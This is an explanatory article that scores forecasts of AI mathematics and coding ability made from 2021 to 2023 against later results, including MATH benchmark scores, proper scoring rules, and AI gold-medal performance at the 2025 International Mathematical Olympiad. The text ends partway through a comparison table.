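# Forecasts of superhuman AI mathematics and coding, scored against results from 2023 to 2026

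## What was forecast in 2023 and how a forecast is scored

A forecast of AI progress is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do, with a date or a probability attached. Mathematics and programming attract many such forecasts, partly because a machine can often check whether a proof or a program is correct. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large quantities of text to predict what comes next. By early 2023 they could write working programs and answer many competition problems for school students. Crowds, tournament forecasters and individual researchers made numerical forecasts of how far those abilities would go and how soon.

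*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) contains one of the more specific forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, published it on his blog, Bounded Regret, on 7 June 2023, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He expected "GPT2030", his name for a hypothetical large language model of the year 2030, to be superhuman at coding and mathematics, among other tasks.

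He expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems, meaning precise statements that someone else supplies. He predicted that it would also outcompete most of them at research, because mathematics needs no laboratory and a machine can check a finished proof. He estimated that the United States had only about 3,000 mathematicians, and that many copies of the model running in parallel could produce ten or more times the yearly output of mathematicians every few days. By the end of the post, he was claiming that the system could automate almost all mathematics research.

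He predicted that GPT2030 would be superhuman at programming, including programming machine-learning experiments, but that graduate students and research scientists would still direct the work and judge the results. His "very rough" guess was that the model could work for the equivalent of several human days before someone had to reset or steer it. He described the whole forecast as his median bet, meaning that he thought it was about as likely to be too strong as too weak.

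### Extending a trend

Steinhardt blamed most surprise at AI progress on what he called zeroth-order forecasting, in which people look at the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. He preferred first-order forecasting, which means measuring how fast a quantity has been changing, extending that rate forward, and then considering why it might slow down or speed up. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a set of notes from his forecasting course, defines the zeroth-order version more strictly, as the assumption that today will look like yesterday. That assumption works well for homework times and many government statistics but badly for anything that grows quickly.

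The notes use the coronavirus in February 2020 as their main example. A zeroth-order forecast assumed that the world at the end of March would look as it had in mid-February. A first-order forecast that extended the trend in available intensive-care beds would also have predicted little change, but extending the trend in case numbers gave the right warning. Forecasting well therefore depends largely on choosing which quantity to extend and on what scale, since a straight line through the logarithm of a number means exponential growth in the number itself.

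Trends also stop. Tesla's revenue grew by around 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and if that growth continued, its revenue would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035. The computation used in the largest AI training runs grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, but more recent growth has been about twofold a year, according to a footnote added to the same notes a year after the original lecture.

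The same problem arises with test scores, which cannot pass 100%. MATH is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of competition mathematics problems. The best score on it was about 50% in June 2022, and Steinhardt put the rate of improvement at more than 30 points a year. A straight line from there reaches 100% early in 2024 and 125% at the start of 2025. Anyone extending that trend had to decide where it would flatten, and could not determine that from the data. Steinhardt expected scores to keep rising because of fewer arithmetic slips, better step-by-step reasoning, better data, and automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check.

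The gap between the benchmarks and the headline claim is larger. In 2023 nobody had measured over time what share of professional mathematicians a language model could beat at proving theorems. Steinhardt could extrapolate scores on MATH, but he had to judge what they implied about professional mathematics. Critics at the time disputed the extrapolation itself. One accepted his forecasts about speed and copying but rejected the forecast of superhuman abilities, because experiments had found that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4, learned shortcuts for multi-step problems instead of the general procedure. Others replied that a model of 2030 need not be a transformer, and that the negative results did not cover the aids researchers use with transformers.

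### The starting point in June 2023

On LeetCode, a website of practice problems for programming interviews, GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on problems that appeared after its training data ended. It did less well on Codeforces, a site that runs timed programming contests. Steinhardt cited DeepMind's AlphaCode system as level with the median competitor there. That is about right but slightly generous, since *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated that, on average across ten contests, 54.3% of participants did better than the system. The figure varied widely between contests, from 20.9% to 73.9%.

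For harder coding problems, Steinhardt used APPS, a collection whose top tier comes from programming competitions. He reported a rise from 7.8% for AlphaCode to 25.5% for Parsel, a method that has a language model split a problem into small functions, write many versions of each, and search for a combination that passes the tests. *Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compares the 25.5% with an earlier best of 14.5%, which implies a much slower rise. The 25.5% also allowed eight decompositions of each problem with sixteen versions of every function, equivalent to 128 complete programs, and a problem counted as solved if any combination worked.

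The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google model. According to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the largest Minerva model produced 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer, which was right 50.3% of the time. Voting helps because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong answers vary. It only works for problems with a short final answer, so it can't be used for proofs.

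From these levels Steinhardt looked ahead with the help of Metaculus, a public website that pools many people's forecasts into one community forecast.

| Milestone | Forecast as of June 2023 | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 92% by 2025 | Metaculus community |
| 80% on competition-level APPS problems | median date 2027 | Metaculus community |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | median date 2028 | Metaculus community |
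| Better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | by 2030 | Steinhardt |

The MATH question asks what score AI will reach by a fixed date. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, put it to the Metaculus community eighteen months before Steinhardt's post, and the answer turned out to be 94.8%. The APPS and IMO questions ask when AI will reach a given achievement. The APPS question, Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level…* (2021), requires success on the first try, so Parsel's 25.5%, which used 128 programs, isn't comparable with the 80% threshold. The true starting point was lower, so the forecast was bolder than it looks in the post.

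In a footnote about the last row, Steinhardt gave a 50% chance that GPT2030 would outperform the median member of a university mathematics faculty on theorems drawn at random from a combinatorics journal.

### Superhuman compared with whom

Steinhardt uses "superhuman" to compare machines with different groups of people. For theorem proving, the bar is "most professional mathematicians". For coding, he thought 80% on APPS would exceed all but the very best humans. He also supported the mathematics forecast by citing olympiad gold, which would put a machine level with the world's best school students, who are not professionals. A reader who takes "superhuman" to mean better than everybody will think he forecast more than he did.

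Other sources also use "superhuman" inconsistently. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that on many benchmarks "superhuman" has meant only a score above average human accuracy. Under a stricter scale by Morris and colleagues, summarised in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), a system is competent at a task if it outperforms more than 50% of people, expert above 90%, virtuoso above 99%, and superhuman only if it outperforms everyone. Even these ratings depend on the comparison group. A system that outperforms most mathematicians is merely competent when compared with mathematicians, but at least a virtuoso when compared with the general public.

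Steinhardt's forecast concerned specific tasks, so a model's failure at an unrelated task does not count against it. A system can be superhuman at one task and fail at others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, cannot do anything else. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks, but acknowledges that current models are already superhuman in many respects.

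Calling a system "superhuman" is informative only if the comparison is specified, and three comparisons are enough to sort the forecasts on mathematics and coding. A system may be better than most professionals, as Steinhardt forecast for theorem proving. It may be better than the best human. Or it may do something no human has done, such as proving a statement that people have tried and failed to prove. A system could meet the third standard by settling an obscure open problem that few people had attempted, and still be a weaker mathematician than the best human, or than most professionals.

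### Scores for dates and probabilities

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cara each forecast in June 2023 when a machine will first win a certain crossword championship. All three give the end of 2028 as their median date, meaning they think a machine is as likely to win by then as to win later or never. But Ana gives a 25% chance of a win by the end of 2025, Ben 5% and Cara 1%. A machine wins in August 2025.

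Their median dates were equally wrong, about three years and four months too late. Their probabilities differed, and there are two common ways to score those. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Bits of surprise are the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

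| Chance given to a win by the end of 2025 | Brier score, win | Bits, win | Brier score, no win | Bits, no win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 25% | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Ben, 5% | 0.90 | 4.3 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Cara, 1% | 0.98 | 6.6 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The Brier score hardly separates Ben from Cara, though Cara thought the win five times less likely. The logarithmic score, measured in bits, separates them clearly. Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, lecture notes from the same Berkeley course, write that the logarithmic rule is more sensitive at small probabilities, which may be good or bad depending on what one wants to reward. This sensitivity is mostly good for scoring forecasts of events that most people thought unlikely, but a single careless forecast of 0.1% for an event that then happens can outweigh a long record of sensible forecasts.

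Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect the best score only when they announce the probability they believe. Some more obvious rules lack this property. One would award forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. Zhang and Ding show that under this rule, someone who believed in a 60% chance of snow would do best by announcing 100%, because the expected reward for announcing *q* is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), which keeps rising with *q*. Under the Brier score, someone who believes *p* and announces *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope in *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The expected logarithmic penalty is smallest at the same point.

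Brier scores from different authors are not always comparable. Zhang and Ding add up the squared gaps over all possible outcomes, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so Ana's 0.56 becomes 1.13. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) uses a single squared gap, as the table does. This version runs from 0 to 1, and a person who answers 50% to every question gets a score of 0.25 and one bit of surprise each time.

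Bits are useful for comparing two forecasters. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano recorded a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow AI safety researcher, that began in November 2021. Christiano gave an 8% probability to an AI reaching gold standard at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. A gold would put Yudkowsky one bit ahead, because he had given it twice the probability. No gold would put Christiano only about an eighth of a bit ahead, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. A single question like this gives little evidence of who forecasts better, and Christiano wished for a bigger portfolio of bets.

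### Early results and forecasts not yet due

If an event comes before the median date, the forecast was borne out early. The forecaster was right about the direction but too slow about the timing. The timing error should count against the forecast, because a gold medal in 2025 would confirm the direction of a forecast of 2060 as well as one of 2028. Only the timing distinguishes a good forecaster from someone who vaguely believes that machines will eventually succeed. Timing was also the purpose of Steinhardt's exercise, since he wanted people to be surprised in 2023, while they still had years to prepare. A forecast that is three years too late takes away much of that time.

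A median date alone gives only a minimum for the surprise. If a crowd's median is 2028, the crowd gave at most a 50% chance to any earlier deadline, so an event that meets an earlier deadline carries at least one bit of surprise. The exact amount depends on how widely the crowd spread its probability, which the median does not show but quartiles partly do. One version of the Metaculus community's forecast for the APPS milestone had its median in April 2027, with a quarter of the probability before late July 2025 and another quarter after mid-November 2029.

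Crowd forecasts also change over time, so a score must be tied to the date of the forecast. The median on the olympiad question, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), later moved from 2028 to April 2026. Scoring the later figure would make the 2023 crowd look more accurate than it was. It would also mean scoring a different question, because the wording had changed to require an open-source system.

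Software abilities rarely vanish once built, so a forecast that gives an ability a 50% chance of existing in 2030 implies a median arrival date of about 2030. As of December 2026, such a forecast may have come true early, but it cannot have failed, because several years remain. A tally of settled cases therefore contains only successes. If a forecaster named ten milestones for 2030 and four have happened, all four settled cases came early, which suggests a strong bias towards caution, but the other six may all arrive in 2035.

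To correct for this, a scorer can compare how many milestones the forecaster expected by now with how many have been met, and include those still outstanding in the score. Levermore (2023) did this for the narrow tasks in a 2016 survey of AI experts. By his reckoning, the experts' median forecasts implied that nine milestones should already have been met, and ten had been. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% throughout. Their timing seems better than that score suggests, since moving all the forecasts later by a factor of 1.5 worsened it to 0.26, and moving them sooner by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. Levermore counted a milestone as met only if AI developers had publicly met it.

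### Wins that may not carry over

A forecast can come true exactly as worded and still mislead. People asked about olympiad medals and APPS scores because they took them as signs of wider abilities in research mathematics and professional software work. A narrow win is success on one kind of task that does not carry over to the wider ability the task was meant to indicate. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with "Chmess", a game the philosopher Daniel Dennett invented that differs from chess in just a few rules. In this analogy, developers build systems that are very good at Chmess and then announce that the systems can play chess, though nobody has tested whether they can.

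The olympiad shows how this could happen. It sets six problems worth seven points each, and some types can be solved by mechanical methods too tedious for any contestant to carry out by hand. A former IMO silver medallist, commenting on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, went through the 2015 paper and found two geometry problems of this kind, an equation in whole numbers, a functional equation and an easy combinatorics problem. A purpose-built program might have scored 35 of the 42 points without coming close to solving the sixth problem. A machine could therefore win gold with very little of the inventiveness that a gold medal indicates in a teenager.

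Christiano wrote down beforehand what he would conclude from a gold medal, to avoid reading too much into one. A gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would learn little from it about "deep facts about intelligence", and little about whether trends can be extrapolated, because the olympiad had almost no trend to extrapolate. A silver or bronze would not change his views on any of this.

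The date of a win shows whether it was early, but judging whether it was narrow requires evidence from other tasks: new problems of the same type, problems of a different type, and the professional work that the contest was supposed to represent.

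## Scores on the MATH competition benchmark, 2021 to 2025

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, each with a worked solution. Hendrycks, Burns, Steinhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, set aside 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he could pick. He can pick two yellow marbles, which gives one pair, or one each of two of the four colours, which gives six, so the answer is 7.

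A program marks each response by comparing the final answer, which the model puts inside a box, with the correct one. The program standardizes the format first, so 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same. The working does not affect the score, which makes marking easy and objective but means a model can get credit for bad reasoning. For example, one problem asks for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) when a and b are positive, a is larger than b, and ab = 8. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote a series of unjustified inequalities and reached the correct answer, 8.

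For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and worked by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A student who had qualified for the USA Mathematical Olympiad several times got 18, as did a three-time IMO gold medalist, who lost marks only through arithmetic slips. The best language model scored 6.9% on the full test.

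The paper forecast little improvement from larger models. Making GPT-2 fifteen times bigger had raised its score from 5.4% to 6.9%, and on that trend a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to reach 40%. Having the best model write out a solution before answering lowered its score to 5.3%, probably because one early mistake led to errors in the later steps.

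### The 2021 forecasts and Minerva

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best MATH score on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The prize pool for MATH was $5,000, or about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 participants.

| Best score by 30 June | Hypermind, 2021 | Later median forecasts | Result |
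|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | none | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | Hypermind 64.1%, Steinhardt 73%, Metaculus 74% (all July 2022) | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | Metaculus 83% (July 2022), 88.9% (August 2023) | between 69.6% and 94.8% |
| 2025 | 52% | Metaculus 88% (July 2022) | at least 94.8% |

The last two results are bounds. Barnett's Metaculus question recorded a best score of 94.8% by January 2025, and a record cannot fall.

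Steinhardt found the forecast of 52% for 2025 startlingly high when he first saw it, but Google's Minerva almost reached that score three years early. Google built Minerva by taking PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters that scored 8.8% on MATH, and training it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Its method of collecting the web pages preserved formulas, which earlier methods had often stripped out. According to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, this training raised the score to 33.6% with a single attempt at each problem. Majority voting among 64 attempts added another 17 points.

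Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The best published score before that was still 6.9%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The size of the official miss was therefore partly luck. But even without Minerva, the forecast underestimated what was technically possible, since an OpenAI model already on public sale scored 19.1% when Google's researchers tested it.

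Low pay doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one already reached in 2022. Steinhardt thought most machine-learning researchers would have done worse, though few had written down a forecast.

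The published evidence was misleading. Scores did rise with model size, but model size was the wrong quantity to extrapolate. Minerva passed 40% with roughly 10²³ times fewer parameters than the trend required, because Google had changed the training text and the way the model answered. Writing out the steps had lowered GPT-2's scores, but it became one of the main reasons for Minerva's success once models made fewer mistakes per step. Researchers had also tried only a few models and methods on MATH by 2021. A low score after so few attempts is weak evidence that a problem is hard, so forecasters should have spread their probability much more widely.

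### Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023

Steinhardt responded in July 2022 with his own forecast. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, he described spending an hour with his research group estimating the score in several ways. Extending the rate of progress since March 2021 gave 85% by June 2023. Scores on other benchmarks had often jumped and then slowed, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, which gave 71%. Adding up the improvements that seemed within reach also gave about 71%, provided that a large organisation made the effort. He allowed a 12% chance of almost no progress, since only a few papers a year were likely to raise the record.

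His combined median was 71%. He then raised it to 73% because the Metaculus community's forecast was 74%, so the two forecasts are not independent. He gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to a score above 90%.

The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of that distribution. It came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). The team trained a version of GPT-4 to write solutions one step per line, and paid people to label individual steps as good, bad or neutral. They used about 800,000 of these labels to train a second model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and scored each solution by multiplying those probabilities. For each problem, they submitted the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 attempts. The paper's main result was that 78.2% of the answers submitted this way were right.

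That figure was ineligible because the forecasting question excluded any system trained on the test set. The team had moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the second model's training set to have enough material for labelling. The 69.6% score came from GPT-4 with plain majority voting, without the second model. Both scores were measured on the remaining 500 problems. The standard error for a sample of that size is about two points, so Steinhardt's median was less than two standard errors from the result.

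His forecast would have held up under a looser rule as well. By interpolation, 78.2% falls at about the 64th percentile of his distribution.

### Which improvements arrived

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt checked whether he had been right for the reasons he had written down. The table compares his list from July 2022 with his later estimate of what each source contributed.

| Source of improvement | Points expected in 2022 | Points estimated in 2023 |
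|---|---|---|
| Choosing among attempts better than by majority vote | 8, perhaps up to 25 | none under the rules |
| Further training on more mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | not on the list | 2 |

Two of the entries show what he had left out. He had estimated the benefit of a bigger model while holding its training data fixed, though developers usually increase both together. He had also assumed that a new record-holder would match Minerva in every respect and improve on it in some. But the OpenAI team's collection of mathematical text contained only about 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments), while Google had trained Minerva on 26 billion.

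The 8 points for step-by-step reasoning are the least certain entry. Steinhardt attributed them to a stage in which Lightman and colleagues collected GPT-4's solutions, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. They intended this stage only to teach the model a format. Steinhardt made his estimate by analogy with a different benchmark of school word problems, on which similar training had raised a model's score from 74% to 82%. Nobody ran an experiment to separate these effects for MATH. His entries also add up to 18 points, while the record rose by 19.3.

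Steinhardt rated his reasoning "good but not great", which seems fair. The improvement he had ranked first added almost nine points, but in a form that broke the rules. He had underestimated the effect of a larger model and overestimated the effect of more mathematical text. These errors partly cancelled, which brought his forecast closer to the result, so the 41st percentile is weaker evidence of skill than it appears.

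### Scores with a code interpreter

In August 2023, two months after the question closed, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH with GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs while working on a problem. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such a score should count towards later forecasts.

The objection was that running a program changes what the test measures. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. A contestant has to notice that adding the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5 counts each multiple of 15 twice. Since those multiples should not be counted at all, the contestant subtracts their number twice to get 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401. A program can check all thousand numbers in an instant, and writing it only requires understanding the question. Many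 problems from the AIME, one of the harder contests in MATH, can be solved by this kind of brute force. The contests ban calculators for the same reason, and the six students had worked without them.

One reader replied that the distinction was artificial for a machine, since the calculator runs on the same hardware and a network could in principle contain its own calculator. The response was that a human brain is also a computing device, and an exam that bans calculators does not ban mental arithmetic.

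The rules were unclear about whether models could use calculators. Someone had stated the no-calculator restriction in a comment under a Metaculus question in early 2022, but the eligibility rules Steinhardt quoted for his forecast did not cover tools. He had listed calculators among the possible improvements and given about a 50% chance that somebody would try one if a major laboratory worked on mathematics that year. The best scores with and without a program differed by almost 15 points, more than the gap between any two of the median forecasts for June 2023.

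Allowing or banning computer tools is defensible, but forecasters need to know which rule applies, and a series of scores is of little use if the rule changes partway through. The ban is essential for comparing machines with students or contestants, but it matters less for predicting how useful a system will be to mathematicians, who also have computers.

Models soon passed 84.3% without running programs. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, scored 94.8%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward that taught it to make better use of its written reasoning. The Metaculus forecast that Steinhardt had quoted in June 2023 was 92%, which was 2.8 points too low. Comparing errors is more informative near the top of the scale. The crowd expected the best system to get 8% of the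 problems wrong, and o1 got 5.2% wrong, about a third fewer.

### Which forecasters did best

Steinhardt ranked five sets of forecasts in his 2023 review. He put Metaculus's forecasts and his own roughly level at the top, followed by those of the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), then the tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The XPT was a 2022 exercise in which 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters were generalists with strong records on many kinds of question.

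The ranking covers two benchmarks, and MATH alone would give a different order. Hypermind came last because its forecast for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, was far off. On MATH, Steinhardt thought Hypermind's updated forecast beat both his own and Metaculus's, because it was narrower and still included the result. He had set the questions, entered a forecast and reserved the right to settle unclear cases, which he called "a bit sketchy". The 2023 outcome did not depend much on his discretion, since the ban on training with test problems was explicit.

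Steinhardt had to guess more when judging the XPT groups, because the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 and neither year had arrived. He treated the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 as if it were correct. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. If either group's distribution had been right, the chance for that group would have been 5%.

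The later results supported his ordering of these two groups. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…*, domain experts had given the MATH outcome a 21.4% probability and superforecasters 9.3%. That is 2.2 bits of surprise for the experts and 3.4 for the superforecasters. The institute's summary does not define the range of scores that counted as "the outcome", so the difference between the groups is more informative than either number. The experts also did better on MMLU, where they gave the outcome a 25% probability and the superforecasters 7.2%.

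Knowing about recent results seems to account for part of the difference. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 score was only 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had already achieved or was about to achieve. The AI experts were more likely to have heard of it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second stage but remained behind the experts. Their disadvantage was specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across the 38 questions, on all topics, that had resolved by mid-2025.

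Forecasters had an easier task in 2023 than in 2022. In 2021 the best score was 6.9% and nobody knew which methods would work, so the record might have stayed the same or risen by 40 points. A year later the best score was 50.3%, Google had published its method, and several improvements were clearly available. The 100% maximum also limited how far anyone could underestimate progress. Everyone had just seen a forecast fail badly, and Steinhardt raised his estimate partly because his earlier one had been too low. He also made his distribution wide enough to allow for another surprise. One good year on two benchmarks does not show that he or Metaculus could have foreseen a change of method like the one in 2022.

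### What a high score on MATH can show

A score of 94.8% shows that a machine can find the answers to most school competition problems, including many that university students miss. The score met the forecasts as stated. It is much weaker evidence of how the machine compares with strong mathematicians, because MATH could not distinguish between them even in 2021. The three-time IMO gold medallist and the student who had only qualified for the national olympiad both scored 90%, and a model that beats them by five points may only make fewer arithmetic errors.

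A correct answer also does not guarantee correct reasoning. Google's researchers read a smaller Minerva model's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers came with faulty or incomplete reasoning. The figure was 30% at the hardest level, but they sampled only 20 problems there, so it is based on a handful of cases. Later models may reason much more reliably, but rising final-answer scores cannot establish that.

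Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, is harder to rule out because people discuss MATH problems on many websites. Lightman and colleagues removed matching passages from their mathematical training text, but acknowledged that they could have missed reworded problems. They also tested their system on 84 questions from AMC contests held after GPT-4's general training data had been compiled. Using majority voting, it answered 32.8% correctly, compared with 69.6% on MATH. MATH includes many easier problems, so the gap may reflect harder AMC questions, memorised MATH answers, or both. Google's team checked for memorisation more directly by changing the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that Minerva had solved. They found no clear tendency for it to do better on the originals.

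Once the best systems score in the mid-nineties on MATH, the test is saturated, meaning the gap left below 100% is too small to tell them apart. Harder collections can still distinguish them. *MathNet*, for example, contains 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. When it appeared in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on its problem-solving task and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.3%.

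A harder set of questions does not remove the other limitation of MATH, that none of its problems requires a proof. Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 was about proving theorems. A mathematician proving a theorem already has the statement and must supply the argument, which the marking program for MATH does not check.

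## Gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) write proofs for three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Human graders mark each problem out of 7 and give at most 1 point for a right answer without a proof. The contest is therefore closer than MATH to the theorem proving in Steinhardt's forecast, although the organisers choose problems for school students and already know the solutions.

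The score needed for a medal depends on how well the students do, with gold going to roughly the top 8%. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten contests up to 2024, and the other seven required five. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, called medals "a fickle metric" for machines. Whether a program wins gold might depend on whether the students struggled with the kinds of problem that suit it.

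### Forecasts from 2021 to 2023

The bet on an olympiad gold came out of a November 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky about how smoothly AI improves. Christiano thought giant jumps were unlikely in any field where many people were already making slow, steady progress. Yudkowsky expected more surprises and thought little about the future was predictable. They had trouble finding near-term events to which they assigned different odds, and the olympiad was one of the few they found.

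Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that a machine would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025. Few people had worked on theorem proving, and he suspected that existing algorithms lacked some key technique, so he would not have been surprised by a run of shocking results in 2023 followed by a gold in 2024. Christiano agreed that more money and effort could bring a lot of progress, but he did not expect gold so soon.

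Christiano first put the chance of gold below 4%. He then checked how many solutions gold had required at each of ten recent contests. Gold looked feasible for a very strong theorem-proving program at two of them, tough but possible at four, and unlikely at four. He raised his estimate to 8%, which he published in February 2022 along with a 4% chance of solving a contest's hardest problem.

He later described the route to gold that had worried him most in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A fairly traditional theorem prover would solve the easiest problem of each day, plus some problems in geometry, inequalities, functional equations or whole-number equations, in a year when 28 points were enough for gold. He had thought it very unlikely that a large language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, which involve counting and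 arranging things and often require contestants to invent a method from scratch.

Some readers of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* were more optimistic. One gave 30%, on intuition alone, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%. A third had placed bets on the new prediction market that lowered its price from 58% to 40%. The market used play money, and traders had little reason to tie it up for more than three years to correct a wrong price.

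Participants in the XPT, a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, were more pessimistic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to the gold-medal result AI achieved in July 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. The Metaculus community's median date for an olympiad gold was 2039 in November 2021 and had moved to 2028 by June 2023, when Steinhardt quoted it.

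Christiano also wrote that if he lost the bet, he would expect transformative AI sooner and raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI abilities, from 30% to 50%. A gold would be evidence that progress depended more on whether somebody made a serious engineering effort and less on steadily scaling up models. He would also have to consider that his error bars were too narrow. But he would learn little about whether progress is gradual in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted so little investment.

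### The silver-standard score of 2024

AI systems became good at olympiad geometry before the rest of the contest. By April 2024, researchers had solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems by combining AlphaGeometry, a specialised Google DeepMind system, with an older algebraic method. Human gold medallists averaged 25.9.

That July, Google DeepMind tested two systems on a whole contest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved three of the other five. Together they scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal that year. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) later described the system in detail.

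The conditions were much easier than those students face. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledged that experts had first translated the problems into formal languages and that the computation had taken two to three days. A score of 28 points would have won gold in three of the previous ten years, but it would not have won Yudkowsky the bet, because the bet's terms included the contest's time limit.

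AlphaProof's most impressive result was problem 6, which almost no student solved. The problem gives one property of a function and asks for a proof that the function must have another. A human solver would first establish some general facts, for example that the function never takes the same value twice, and build on those. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly, in what Epoch AI described as a long and tedious case-by-case analysis. The organisers' guide for graders lists seven solutions, none of which resembles AlphaProof's.

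AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Christiano found this pattern of results close to what he had expected from a theorem prover, and estimated that a system with this level of ability would win gold in 10–20% of years. Until then, his expectations about how machines would approach a gold medal had held up well.

### Two scores of 35 in 2025

The 2025 contest took place in Queensland, Australia, on 15 and 16 July, with 641 students from 112 countries. OpenAI announced a gold-level score on 19 July, and Google DeepMind did the same on 21 July. Each company's model solved problems 1 to 5 but failed problem 6, scoring 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reported that five students got full marks.

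| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | Unreleased experimental reasoning model |
| Format | Official problem statements in, written proofs out | Official problem statements in, written proofs out |
| Time | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Graders | IMO coordinators, using the criteria for students | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree |
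| Olympiad preparation | Extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions, general hints on IMO problems | No IMO-specific model, according to OpenAI |

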